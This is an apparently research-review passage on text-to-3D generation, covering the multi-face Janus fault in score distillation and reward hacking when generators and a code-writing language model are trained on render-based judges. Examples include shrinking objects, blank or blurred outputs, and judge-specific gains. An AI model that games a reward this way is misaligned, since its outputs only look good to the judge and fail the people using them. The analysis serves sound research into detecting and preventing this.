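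Hong and colleagues located the bias within the correction itself. For a picture x, a camera c and a prompt y, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(x given c, y) = log p(x) + log p(c, y given x) + a constant

The gradient of the first term makes the picture more like images in general, which pulls it towards common viewpoints, especially early on when the render is still a blur. The gradient of the second term, the pose-prompt gradient, should make the picture fit both the camera angle and the prompt, but these can conflict. A smile is visible only from the front, so when Hong and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "back view of a smiling dog", the word "smiling" biased the image towards a front view.

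Fei and colleagues add that an image model isn't tied to one particular dog. Each target can show a different animal in a different posture. A dog photographed from behind may be looking over its shoulder, so even a correct back view can put a face on the wrong side.

### Correcting the view prompts and the guidance

The first remedy was to add view words, such as "front view", to the prompt, but the fault remained common in methods that did this. Another remedy is a negative prompt, which steers the image model away from a description. When the camera is behind a panda, the negative prompt "a panda, front view" steers the model away from pandas as well as from front views. With a standard form of negative prompting, Armandpour and colleagues got acceptable back views only 2.0 percent of the time.

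The Perp-Neg method splits the negative prompt's correction into a part parallel to the main prompt's correction and a part perpendicular to it, and subtracts only the perpendicular part. This raised the success rate to 40.4 percent for back views and 73.1 percent for side views. The gain in 3D was smaller. Over six prompts with 14 attempts each, the number of objects without the Janus problem rose from 6 to 17 out of 84. The prompt "cute pig" failed all 14 times. In the larger test by Fei and colleagues, Perp-Neg lowered the rate of the problem only from 69 to 64 percent.

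Hong and colleagues made three changes. They capped the size of the corrections, because large ones tended to add extra beaks, horns and faces, and raised the cap during optimisation. They used a language model to find and delete prompt words, such as "smiling", that conflict with the view. They also narrowed the range of angles that counts as the front. Among 41 prompts for things with countable faces, the share of objects with the right number of faces rose from 29.3 to 68.3 percent. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to Stable Diffusion's poor handling of view words.

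The 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues strengthens the influence of the view words and skips an update when, according to CLIP, the target picture doesn't match the intended view. These changes brought the ratio of front, side and back targets to 1.2:1:1. Across three base methods, the Janus rate fell from 75–80 percent to 30–35 percent. Each rate is based on only 20 prompts, so a single object changes it by five percentage points.

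Their later method steers the image model with examples. In the version described in *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (2025), Stable Diffusion first draws 20 "back view" images for the prompt, and CLIP picks the three that fit best. The method then nudges each correction towards the internal features of those images. The 2026 paper reports that this reduces the Janus rate by about 10 percent on average, so much of the problem remains.

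### Why every view seeks the same peak

These remedies treat the image model as the source of the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, instead blame the objective. For each camera, score distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, between two distributions of noisy pictures. One is q, the renders of the object from that camera. The other is p, the pictures the image model expects for the prompt. The divergence has two parts:

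KL(q, p) = −(average of log p over pictures from q) − H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when its pictures are more varied, so this term would normally reward variety. But one object seen from one camera gives exactly one picture, and adding noise turns that picture into a cloud whose width depends only on the noise level. Changing the object moves the cloud without widening it, so H(q) is constant and has no effect.

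The remaining objective is maximum likelihood, which makes each picture as probable as possible under p. If p has one main peak, at the front view, optimisation moves each camera's picture towards that peak independently of the others. The same argument applies to variational score distillation, the refinement used in ProlificDreamer (2023), when it optimises a single object.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the image model gives fronts a probability of 1/2 and sides and backs 1/4 each, as in the measured ratio of targets, and that a third of the cameras face the front, a third the sides and a third the back. A correct object then has an average log probability of about −1.16, while an object with a front on every side scores higher, at −0.69. The bias in the images therefore determines which object scores highest, and the objective turns a two-to-one preference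 for fronts into a face on every side. In practice, view prompts and the need to fit all the pictures onto one shape work against this, which is presumably why some objects come out right.

### Rewarding variety, then balance

Wang and colleagues restore the missing reward for variety by pooling the pictures from all cameras and adding the pool's entropy, weighted by λ, to the objective. This entropy depends on the object, because an object with the same face on every side gives a less varied pool.

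In human evaluations over 120 prompts, standard score distillation succeeded 15.0 percent of the time, the variational version 19.2 percent, and the version with the entropy term 55.8 percent. The best results came with λ around 0.5. With λ at 0, the extra faces returned, and with λ at 1, they disappeared but the textures lost realistic detail.

The rough calculation suggests one reason why the entropy term only partly fixes the problem. With λ at 1, the correct object scores −0.06, which now beats the all-front object's unchanged −0.69. But an object that looks like a front from half the cameras gets the highest possible score, 0, because the objective now rewards matching the image model's proportions, including their bias. With λ at 0.5, the highest-scoring share of fronts is two thirds. The entropy term also rewards variety among the pictures even when they appear on the wrong sides of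 the object.

*RecDreamer* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reweights the image model's distribution so that each pose is equally common, using a classifier to sort pictures into poses such as front, back, left and right. In the example, fronts make up 1/2 of the pictures and should make up 1/3, so they get a weight of 2/3, while sides and backs get a weight of 4/3.

With equal shares, an object with extra faces no longer beats a correct one, but it still ties with it. Zheng and colleagues' method can break the tie because it estimates the current shares with a running average during optimisation, so a run of frontal pictures lowers the weight of fronts further. When they used shares estimated in advance instead, they overcorrected a bear and undercorrected a zombie.

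The evidence for this remedy is thinner. Over 22 prompts, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the classifier's pose predictions varied across each object's views. Their method scored 1.25, compared with 1.15 for standard score distillation. But the same classifier had guided the optimisation, so the objects were in effect optimised for the test. With a separate CLIP-based classifier, their method scored 1.038 and standard score distillation scored 1.024.

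### Image models that draw several views together

MVDream (2023) changes the judge more thoroughly. It is an image model that produces several views of one object together, with layers that link the views to each other, and it takes exact camera positions as input instead of words. Its training data was about 70 percent renders of 3D objects and 30 percent ordinary web images. The hand counts by Fei and colleagues, all on the same 100 prompts, show how much difference this makes:

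| Method | Image model supplying the corrections | Objects with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGaussian | Single-view | 87% |
| ProlificDreamer | Single-view | 78% |
| DreamFusion | Single-view | 69% |
| DreamFusion with Perp-Neg | Single-view | 64% |
| DreamGaussian with MVDream | Multi-view | 8% |
| Fei and colleagues, first stage | Multi-view | 1% |
| Fei and colleagues, full method | Multi-view, then both kinds | 6% |
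| MVDream | Multi-view | 0% |

The method by Fei and colleagues has a first stage that uses only MVDream and a second that adds corrections from Stable Diffusion, which judges one view at a time, to make the object more realistic. As they lengthened the second stage from 300 to 1,000 steps, detail improved, but extra faces gradually appeared. A single-view judge can thus add extra faces to an object that didn't have them.

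The improvement in these results may not come from comparing views. MVDream is also given the camera positions and was trained on 3D objects, and either could account for much of the improvement. However, Fei and colleagues found that objects made with MVDream alone often lacked realism and variety, although they measured realism by similarity to images from Stable Diffusion, which favours a method that uses Stable Diffusion.

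Not all multi-view models solve the problem. *ConsDreamer* (2025) notes that two of them, Zero123 and SV3D, often fail to keep shape and texture consistent. *Text-to-3D Generation using Jensen-Shannon Score Distillation* (2025) reports that replacing the KL divergence with a different measure of mismatch reduces Janus faults, but that they persist on objects with both hollows and bulges. The paper suggests multi-view guidance for these objects.

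A lighter option is to share corrections between neighbouring cameras. *CoGrad3D* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores earlier corrections from nearby views and adds the parts that don't interfere with the current one. On 80 prompts, 22.5 percent of its objects had the fault, compared with 52.5 percent for DreamFusion and 20.0 percent for LucidDreamer, an earlier distillation method.

Such rates are comparable only within a paper. Zhang and colleagues found the fault in 80 percent of LucidDreamer's objects in their 2024 test, four times the rate Tong and colleagues found. The two tests used different prompts and may have counted the fault differently.

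### Detecting the fault automatically

Fei and colleagues counted by hand because their automatic detector failed. The detector used CLIP or DINOv2, another image network, to convert each frame of a video of one full turn around the object into a list of numbers. It then flagged every frame whose numbers were close to those of the first frame. For a normal animal, only frames near the start and end of the turn should match. A run of matches in the middle would suggest a face on the back.

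The best accuracy Fei and colleagues achieved in detecting the fault was around 50 percent. The fault rate averages 46 percent across the twelve methods they tested, so if the detection test covered all the objects from those methods, always answering "no fault" would have done slightly better. They suspect that the networks capture overall appearance but not parts such as eyes and ears. They also tried describing the frames with a captioning model, but its descriptions of parts were unreliable. Detection is also difficult because some objects, such as the strawberry and the stack of pancakes in their prompts, should look alike from every side.

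Later multimodal models are much better at describing images, so a detector built on one of them would probably beat 50 percent. What researchers have mostly used instead are indirect measures, which they use to compare methods rather than to flag individual objects:

- Hong and colleagues average the perceptual difference between neighbouring views. This penalises sudden changes, but a head whose faces blend smoothly could score well.
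- Wang and colleagues measure how much the labels from an image classifier vary between views, relative to how uncertain the classifier is about each view. The correction for uncertainty matters, because the raw variety score was highest for standard score distillation, the method with the lowest success rate.
- Zheng and colleagues measure the variety of pose verdicts, as described above.

Hand counts are stronger evidence than the indirect measures, which can contradict them. The debiasing method, the entropy term and Perp-Neg all score worse than standard score distillation on the pose measure used by Zheng and colleagues, although human counts favoured each of them in its own paper. Either those gains didn't carry over to the 22 new prompts, or the measure is a poor guide to extra faces.

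### Generators trained directly on 3D data

Many current generators, including TRELLIS, learn from 3D objects and don't use score distillation to make a shape. They should produce fewer extra faces, because nearly every dog in their training data has one face and the model learns the whole shape at once. But the size of the improvement is unclear, since the 2025 and 2026 comparisons by Zheng, Zhang, Tong and their colleagues all test distillation methods and give no Janus rate for these generators.

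The closest evidence comes from older systems that combine a generator trained on 3D data with an image model. GaussianDreamer starts from a shape made by the 3D generator Shap-E, then refines it by score distillation with a single-view image model. Fei and colleagues found extra faces in 46 percent of its objects. The rate was 66 percent for GSGEN, which uses the 3D generator Point-E both for the starting shape and to guide optimisation. A sound starting shape therefore did not reliably prevent extra faces when each view was scored separately, which is a reason to check for them again after any training on view-based rewards.

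## Do generators trained on rendered views learn faults the judge misses?

Generators trained on rendered views develop faults, and judges often give the faulty objects high scores. But in nearly all the published examples, the faults are visible in the rendered views, so these examples are only weak evidence that generators learn to neglect what the judge can't see.

A generator trained on rendered views could develop faults for at least three reasons. A blind spot between cameras leaves part of the surface out of every picture, so the reward doesn't penalize faults there. Judge bias leads the judge to favor a fault it can see, or fail to penalize it. Drift moves the generator away from the model that learned from real 3D objects, and the generator loses abilities in the process. Extra cameras fix only blind spots, a better judge fixes only judge bias, and limiting how far training can move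 the generator mainly addresses drift.

### Rewards from colour and from surface normals

*Nabla-R2D3* is the most detailed study of training generators on rendered views, because Liu and colleagues compare four ways of fine-tuning the same generators on the same judges. Their main generator is DiffSplat, which turns a prompt into Gaussian splats.

Their cameras can be placed at any azimuth, but never more than 20 degrees above or below the horizontal. These views leave few blind spots on the outside of an object, though they never show the inside. From the lowest elevation, the underside of a seat still appears at 34 percent of its full depth, enough to show a large tear.

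Two of the judges grade coloured pictures. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive people would find a picture and ignores the prompt. HPSv2 predicts which picture people would prefer for a given prompt. The third reward is the surface-normal check against masked geometry:

R_normal(z) = average over cameras of ⟨true normals, predicted normals⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is 1 when two directions match exactly. DiffSplat scores 0.895 on this measure before fine-tuning and 0.920 after fine-tuning with the best of the four methods.

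Two of those methods, ReFL and DRaFT, trace the reward back through the renderer and push the generator directly towards higher scores. DDPO uses only the scores themselves, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues' own method uses the traced-back reward too, but it aims for a compromise with the original generator:

target probability of z ∝ p_base(z) × R(z)^β

Here p_base(z) is the original generator's probability of making the object z, and β sets the weight of the reward. An object that the original generator would almost never make stays rare unless the judge's reward is high enough to outweigh its low probability.

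The table shows the results for Aesthetic Score on 60 prompts that the fine-tuning did not use, with 32 objects per prompt.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | FID | CLIP similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.72 | 55 | 34.6 |
| ReFL | 5.82 | 353 | 21.9 |
| DRaFT | 5.51 | 338 | 22.9 |
| DDPO | 4.54 | 173 | 32.6 |
| Nabla-R2D3 | 6.44 | 218 | 25.9 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. Liu and colleagues use it to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a generator from its original behaviour. The original generator's baseline score is 55.

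A generator has to make different chairs to make more attractive ones, so a higher FID isn't a fault in itself. The fall in CLIP similarity is more of a concern because it means the objects matched their prompts less closely. With ReFL, CLIP similarity dropped by more than a third while the judge's reward rose. Nabla-R2D3 did better than ReFL and DRaFT but still lost a quarter of it.

The choice of judge seems to explain much of this loss. With HPSv2 as the judge, CLIP similarity fell only to 32.4 under ReFL and rose slightly to 35.4 under Nabla-R2D3. The cameras were the same for both judges, but only HPSv2 takes the prompt as input.

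Nabla-R2D3 doesn't always get the highest reward. On HPSv2, DRaFT reached 0.327 and Nabla-R2D3 reached 0.279, although DRaFT also moved much further from the original generator (an FID of 225 against 131). In a separate comparison, training Nabla-R2D3 for 600 steps instead of 200 raised its Aesthetic Score from 5.29 to 6.24, but also raised its FID from 114 to 205. For their illustrated comparison on Aesthetic Score, Liu and colleagues picked versions with high rewards but no significant signs of overfitting, so readers can't tell from those pictures how common faults are.

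### Damage in plain view

The DDPO result is the clearest sign of drift. Its Aesthetic Score fell slightly while its FID tripled, so the generator changed a great deal without earning a higher score. On GaussianCube, another splat generator, DDPO lowered the Aesthetic Score from 4.40 to 4.06 and cut CLIP similarity by a third. If either generator had been exploiting the judge, its score would have risen. On a second version of DiffSplat, however, DDPO left the reward almost unchanged and the FID slightly lower, so DDPO does not always cause this drift.

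Liu and colleagues also show that when their own method trains for too long, animals' feet become unnatural with both Aesthetic Score and HPSv2. Feet are visible from ordinary camera positions, so a blind spot is an unlikely cause. Judge bias and drift could each explain the damage, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

The reward from surface normals fails in another way, because the network that predicts the normals uses only one picture at a time and sometimes predicts relief that isn't there. In one failure, a juice carton with grapes on it, the network presumably treated printed fruit as solid. The reward then pushes the generator to build the mistaken shape. This is another case of judge bias, even though this judge was meant to check the geometry.

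### The same kinds of fault in flat images

If judge bias causes such damage, the damage should also appear in ordinary image generation, where the judge sees the whole output. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator unrelated to the Janus problem. They used four rewards: the human-preference score HPS, an object detector, a language model that checks the image against the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

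Under every reward, the generator produced duplicated limbs, distorted objects and blends of separate things, such as a human body with a bear's head. Camera placement can't have caused these faults, because the generator made flat images, which have no hidden side.

The team then tested the judges directly on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults. HPS picked the clean image 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Aesthetic Score picked it only 42 percent of the time, so it slightly favoured the faulty images. Liu and colleagues used these same two judges, so training may have done little to keep an animal's feet intact, wherever the cameras were placed.

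It is less clear that training created the faults. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, rated the smaller version of Janus-Pro as more realistic after training on any of the four rewards. The larger version started out better, and training on HPS lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475. Some of the smaller model's faults may therefore have existed before training and not been removed by it. The same doubt applies to any faulty 3D object unless researchers also show what the generator made from the same prompt and noise before training on the reward.

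Using a better judge of the same pictures improved realism. Hong, Kao and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine the instructions for a multimodal language model that looks for visible faults. This judge picked the clean image 80 percent of the time. Adding it to HPS raised the larger generator's realism to 0.661, well above its level before training, but lowered aesthetic ratings somewhat.

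### Scores from judges that training did not use

In *OuroReward*, Cui and colleagues test for reward hacking by training generators on one judge's scores and then scoring the results with other judges. HyperScore supplied the reward in the experiment below. Rank2Score is a similar judge from the same research group, ImageReward predicts human preferences between images, and Qwen3-VL is a multimodal language model that grades the renders. Only Uni3D works from the 3D data instead of pictures. The table shows how plain GRPO, with a simple average of the four quality grades as the reward, affected the generators TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2.1.

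| Judge | TRELLIS before | TRELLIS after | Hunyuan3D before | Hunyuan3D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperScore (the reward) | 3.466 | 3.782 | 3.625 | 3.912 |
| Rank2Score | 3.713 | 3.696 | 4.151 | 4.120 |
| CLIPScore | 0.208 | 0.205 | 0.232 | 0.218 |
| ImageReward | 0.362 | 0.364 | 0.519 | 0.498 |
| Uni3D | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.265 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.483 | 6.479 | 6.897 | 6.590 |

For TRELLIS, HyperScore rose by 9 percent and no other judge's score changed by more than 1.5 percent. The scores from Rank2Score, CLIPScore and Uni3D fell, but so slightly that it is safer to read them as showing no improvement than as showing harm. The evidence of harm is stronger for Hunyuan3D, where CLIPScore fell by 6 percent and Qwen3-VL's grade by more than 4 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy may be exploiting "evaluator-specific biases".

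That conclusion fits the numbers, but the test was very unlikely to find faults that the rendered views don't show. Cui and colleagues changed the judge but not the cameras, and five of the six judges use only rendered images. If a chair's underside is torn and no image shows it, adding more image-based judges won't help. Uni3D's score could in principle reflect the tear, but it mostly measures how well the object matches the prompt.

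Training for a higher score doesn't necessarily make hacking worse. Cui and colleagues also tried DiffusionNFT, a training algorithm that learns from the finished objects without storing every refinement step. On TRELLIS, it raised HyperScore to 4.050, compared with 3.782 for GRPO, and scores from all five other judges were also higher. The judge and the number of views were the same, so at least part of GRPO's poor results must come from the training algorithm.

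In the human evaluation, ten people ranked the results for each of 300 prompts. With HyperScore as the reward, plain GRPO won 0.7 percent of the comparisons for TRELLIS, and DiffusionNFT with the full *OuroReward* method won 62.3 percent. The shares of the four trained versions add up to 100 percent, so the untrained TRELLIS was evidently not included. The study therefore shows that people preferred the new method to plain GRPO, but not whether plain GRPO made the objects worse than those from the untrained model.

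### Training on one quality at a time

Cui and colleagues blame much of the trouble on averaging the four quality grades, because raising one grade can lower another. After 100 steps of training TRELLIS on the average, the updates for the geometry and texture grades differed more than those for any other pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 (1 would mean the same direction).

Their alternative trains on the grades in turn. Five-step trial runs on each grade first measure how much improving one helps or hinders the others. The method then picks the order with the least conflict, which for TRELLIS was overall quality, fit with the prompt, geometry and texture. At any moment, the reward is:

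H × current grade + (1 − H) × next grade

H is how much the current grade can still improve, so the weight moves to the next grade as the current one approaches its maximum. A separate procedure selects prompts of suitable difficulty.

With Rank2Score as the reward and DiffusionNFT as the algorithm, the schedule contributed more than the prompt selection:

| Version | Rank2Score (the reward) | ImageReward | Uni3D |
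|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.253 | 0.483 | 0.253 |
| Prompt selection only | 4.374 | 0.567 | 0.258 |
| Schedule only | 4.496 | 0.635 | 0.262 |
| Both | 4.525 | 0.678 | 0.267 |

Taking turns isn't enough by itself. When Cui and colleagues reversed the order but kept the prompt selection, the ImageReward score was 0.501, lower than the 0.567 they got by averaging the grades.

The pictures show animals with duplicated ears and objects with missing parts after training on averaged grades, and more coherent objects after training with the schedule. The judge received six views in both cases, so some of these visible faults seem to depend on how training combined the grades. However, the pictures are selected examples, and nobody counted how often duplicated ears appeared.

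Even with the full method, training still improved the score from whichever judge supplied the reward more than the scores from other judges. When Uni3D supplied the reward, its score for TRELLIS more than doubled, from 0.254 to 0.540, while Qwen3-VL's grade barely changed, from 6.483 to 6.501. Uni3D scores the 3D data directly, without cameras, so this gap can't come from a blind spot between cameras.

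### Small, blank and blurred pictures

Some rewards check whether several views agree, and these have their own loopholes. An early example is *Carve3D* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trained an image model that draws four views of an object on a white background. A second network reconstructed a radiance field from the four pictures, and software rendered it from the same four positions. The closer the renders were to the original pictures, the higher the reward.

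Without a safeguard, the model learned to draw smaller objects. White background always matches white background, so a picture with more of it scores better. If the penalty were a plain average of pixel differences, halving an object's width and height would remove three quarters of it without correcting anything. Xie and colleagues expected longer training to end in entirely white pictures. They prevented this by cropping each picture to a square around the object and enlarging the crop to a fixed size before the comparison.

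Xie and colleagues also tracked drift using the KL divergence between the trained and original models. In one run with no limit on the divergence, it was high at epoch 30 (an epoch here is one round of generating pictures and updating the model), and a generated pug lost its body. At epoch 45, the divergence was lower again and the pictures fitted their prompts better, so the damage followed the distance from the original model more closely than the amount of training. They added a penalty on the divergence and stopped training when the divergence reached a set limit.

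Fifteen people compared the final model with the original. They judged the final model more consistent in 68 percent of responses and were evenly split on which model fitted the prompts better. The final model can produce less fine detail than the original, because the reconstruction network loses detail and the reward penalises any mismatch.

*Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar loopholes in training an image editor to change nine views of a scene together. One reward was based on matching distinctive points between the pictures, and the editor learned to produce textureless pictures with few points to match. Another used estimated depth to map pixels from one view to another and compared their colours. The editor trained with this reward had the lowest matching error of any version, but its pictures were severely blurred. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language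 model, rated their quality 1.41, compared with 5.26 for pictures from the same editor trained with the team's preferred reward.

The preferred reward uses the confidence of VGGT, a network that infers a scene's 3D layout from several pictures. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that VGGT is harder to fool because it was trained on real 3D data. They also compare one picture in each set with a good single-image edit, but when they removed this comparison, the pictures became too smooth again. VGGT therefore appears to share some of the weakness, and the extra comparison helps prevent over-smoothing.

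### Do Janus faults exploit the judge's blind spots?

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat repeated faces as a clear case of a generator exploiting its judge. They write that "the generator reverse-engineers the blind spots of a static 2D-based proxy", and cite a single reference for this.

Generators don't learn faults in parts of the object that no camera sees, because an extra face raises the score only when it is in the picture. It is more plausible that they learn faults the judge misses because it never compares the pictures with each other.

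The best evidence for that reading is *Refining Few-Step Text-to-Multiview Diffusion via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to draw several views of an object from a prompt. With a reward that scored each view separately, the model drew objects with several faces. HyperScore, which scores all the views together, gave more consistent views but less detailed individual pictures. The team then combined the two by maximising the single-view scores while requiring a minimum HyperScore.

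Testing the survey's claim requires a comparison like this one, which changes the judge but keeps the task of drawing a set of views the same. But unlike the single-view judges, HyperScore evaluates the views together and was also trained on ratings of 3D objects. Either difference could explain the better result. The evidence for the extra faces is also limited to a figure with selected examples, with no count.

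Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an actual 3D generator, DiffSplat, with DRaFT and, separately, with Nabla-R2D3. From the same random seed, the DRaFT version produced an object with a severe Janus fault, while the Nabla-R2D3 version produced a sound one. Both methods used the same kind of view-by-view reward, so the lack of comparison between views doesn't cause the fault by itself. Repeating the front wasn't necessary for a high score either, because Nabla-R2D3 scored higher than DRaFT on two of the three judges in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues attribute the fault to overfitting, which is closer to drift than to exploiting the judge.

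"Reverse-engineers" also claims too much. Score distillation trains no generator that could learn how the judge works, yet it often produces Janus faults.

To help explain why an object has extra faces, one can score it and a sound object from the same prompt with the training judge, using the training cameras. If the faulty object scores higher, training favoured it over the sound one. If the scores are equal, the judge failed to prevent the fault. If the faulty object scores lower, drift or a failure of the optimisation is the better explanation.

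### Fixed cameras against random cameras

The most direct test for blind spots would be to train one copy of a generator on fixed cameras and another on random ones, then examine both from camera positions not used in training. Liu, Cui, Xie and their colleagues varied judges, rewards or algorithms in their main comparisons, but not the rule for placing cameras. Wang, Lin and colleagues scored their edited scenes from new viewpoints, where GPT-4.1 gave their method 5.48 and the best competitor 3.23, but they didn't compare fixed with random training cameras either.

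The experiment could work as follows:

1. Make three copies of one generator. Train the first on six fixed cameras in a ring slightly above the object. Train the second on six cameras drawn from all directions, with a new draw for each prompt. Leave the third untrained.
2. Reserve a set of held-out cameras, including some above and below the object, and keep the random draws a few degrees away from them.
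3. Give all three copies the same prompts and the same starting noise.
4. Score every object from both the ring and the held-out cameras, using the training judge, several other judges and people who don't know which copy made it.

If training uses GRPO, all eight objects for a prompt must share the same six cameras. Otherwise an object could score higher than the others because of a flattering camera angle.

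For each trained copy, the gain is its score minus the untrained copy's score from the same cameras. The blind-spot effect is then:

D = [fixed copy's gain from the ring − its gain from held-out cameras] − [random copy's gain from the ring − its gain from held-out cameras]

Suppose the fixed copy gains 0.6 from the ring and 0.1 from the held-out cameras, while the random copy gains 0.4 from both (invented numbers). Then D is 0.5. D compares gains instead of raw scores because the untrained generator may already make poor undersides, and a judge may give low scores to any picture taken from below.

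The three explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Scores from held-out cameras | Verdict of people | Location of the new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spots | The fixed copy loses much of its gain and the random copy keeps most of it | The fixed copy is worse from held-out cameras | On surfaces that the ring doesn't show |
| Judge bias | Both copies keep their gains with the training judge | Neither copy improves as much as the judge suggests, even from the ring | In plain view, on both copies |
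| Drift | Both copies may lose quality | Both get worse as they move away from the original | All over the object |

To isolate the effect of drift, researchers could train a fourth copy of the generator on shuffled scores, so that each object receives a score meant for another. This copy could not learn to exploit the judge, because its scores would not depend on the objects it made. If it shows the same damage after moving equally far from the original generator, drift is enough to explain it.

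Random cameras may also make the generator drift further from the original. Liu and colleagues warn that sampling different views makes the updates noisier and can destabilise training. Comparing the trained copies after equal numbers of steps could therefore make random cameras look worse for reasons unrelated to what they show. Comparing the copies at equal KL divergence from the original generator would largely avoid this problem.

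The experiment is feasible. Fine-tuning took Liu and colleagues at most a day on two graphics cards. About 200 objects per copy would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 10 to 20 percent, if the objects were independent. Each copy would need several training runs, because runs can differ widely. With the default algorithm in *Carve3D*, two of four runs that differed only in random seed failed to improve the reward.

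The training also needs to last long enough for the generator to lose skills it learned from whole objects. Cui and colleagues trained for only 150 steps. If D were close to zero after such a short run, blind spots might still matter in a longer one, so researchers should measure D repeatedly during training.

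## What goes wrong when a program is judged by the picture it draws?

A language model can make a 3D object by writing a program that draws it. A script for Blender, a free 3D editor, might create a chair's seat, add four legs and use a loop to space the slats of the back. The model that writes the code is the policy. A judge that receives only renders sees neither the code nor the hidden parts of the object. It can't tell a script with named, adjustable parts from one that lists hundreds of loose triangles in the same places. Developers also use renders to train and test models that write code for web pages and vector drawings.

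### Rebuilding an object as code

*3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on rebuilding a known object as a Blender script. Each of the 100 target objects comes from a different category, such as birds, crustaceans or staircases. In the most restricted setting, the agent gets one picture of the target. It writes a script, compares a render of the result with the picture, and revises the script three times.

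To score a copy, the software renders it and the target from azimuths of 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The cameras are always higher than the object's middle, so none shows the underside. SigLIP2, an image network similar to CLIP, turns each render into a list of numbers, and the appearance score is the average similarity between paired renders. Because an agent may build its copy facing another way, the software uses the pairing that gives the highest score. Only 4 of the 24 possible pairings correspond to rotating the object about its vertical axis, so the score can miss a cross-view fault in which each side looks right but the sides are in the wrong order.

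Two other kinds of measure use the mesh itself. Chamfer distance spreads 8,192 points over each surface and averages the squared distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. The topology measure compares Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids:

Betti error = (sum of the differences in the three counts) / (sum of the target's three counts)

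The benchmark reports the median of this error over the objects. An empty scene would have an error of 1, and a copy with too many pieces can have an error far above 1. Suppose the target is a stool with one continuous surface, and the script builds it from five overlapping boxes. The counts are 1, 0 and 1 for the target and 5, 0 and 5 for the copy, so the error is 4, although the two stools may look identical from every outside camera. A high Betti error therefore means that the copy has a different structure, which may or may not matter to the person using it.

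### Different winners on appearance and topology

The table gives results for agents that saw one picture of the target. *Coding DINO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores for GPT-6 Astra alongside those of the seven agents in the original paper.

| Agent | SigLIP2 similarity | Chamfer distance | Median Betti error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.941 | 0.010 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.915 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
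| Fable 5 | 0.913 | 0.012 | 0.815 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.913 | 0.017 | 0.835 |
| Opus 5 | 0.910 | 0.015 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.904 | 0.016 | 0.776 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.896 | 0.020 | 0.893 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.833 | 0.028 | 0.921 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best appearance score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks sixth on appearance, has the lowest Betti error. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second on appearance and last on topology. Across the eight agents, appearance has a rank correlation of about zero with topology but about 0.75 with Chamfer distance. Eight agents are too few for precise correlations, but the difference is plausible because filling in a narrow gap between two slats removes a loop while moving few surface points and changing few pixels.

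Giving the seven original agents four pictures instead of one improved appearance more reliably than topology. SigLIP2 similarity rose for all seven, while the median Betti error fell for three, rose for three and stayed the same for one.

Agents did better with direct access to the target. In the least restricted setting, they could open it in Blender and measure it, but were told not to copy it. All seven had a lower Betti error than when they were given one picture, and Opus 5 led on both appearance (0.957) and topology (0.473). In a smaller test on ten objects, Liu, Gong and colleagues gave Opus 5 four pictures plus the sizes, positions and counts of the target's parts. Its Betti error fell from 0.905 to 0.419, while its SigLIP2 similarity rose only from 0.917 to 0.926. The pictures evidently lacked much of the information the agent needed to get the structure right.

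Camera control can reveal an object's interior as well as its surface. In a setting where agents controlled the camera but couldn't take measurements, Opus 5 looked inside the target by adjusting the clipping plane, which hides everything closer to the camera than a chosen distance.

None of these agents trained on the benchmark's scores. The results show what pictures leave undetermined, but only a training experiment can show how a picture-based reward affects the structure.

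### Training on agreement between renders and targets

Yu and colleagues ran such an experiment with CodingDINO. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and connected it to a harness, software that runs the model's code and returns renders and error messages. The model first learned to imitate successful sessions by another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It then trained by group relative policy optimization, with eight attempts per target. A program that failed to run or render earned nothing. The reward for a working Blender script was:

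R = (a₂ + a₃ + d) / 3

Here a₂ and a₃ are the similarity between the target picture and the render, as measured by two image networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and d is how closely the two pictures agree in depth. Another network estimates the depth from the pictures, so the whole reward is view-based. For a still picture, the reward covers a single view.

The final model's appearance score on the 3D benchmark was 0.887, up from 0.436 for the starting model. Its median Betti error, which measures structural mistakes, also rose, from 0.869 to 0.971. However, the intermediate stages don't support the conclusion that reinforcement learning improved appearance by making structure worse.

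| Stage | 3D appearance (SigLIP2) | 3D median Betti error | Web-page structure (TreeBLEU) | Drawing cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.421 | 0.811 |
| Harness added | 0.450 | 0.881 | 0.321 | 0.786 |
| Harness and supervised training | 0.449 | 1.000 | 0.370 | 0.718 |
| After reinforcement learning, single pass | 0.866 | 0.851 | 0.437 | 0.790 |
| After reinforcement learning, with revisions | 0.887 | 0.971 | 0.353 | 0.701 |

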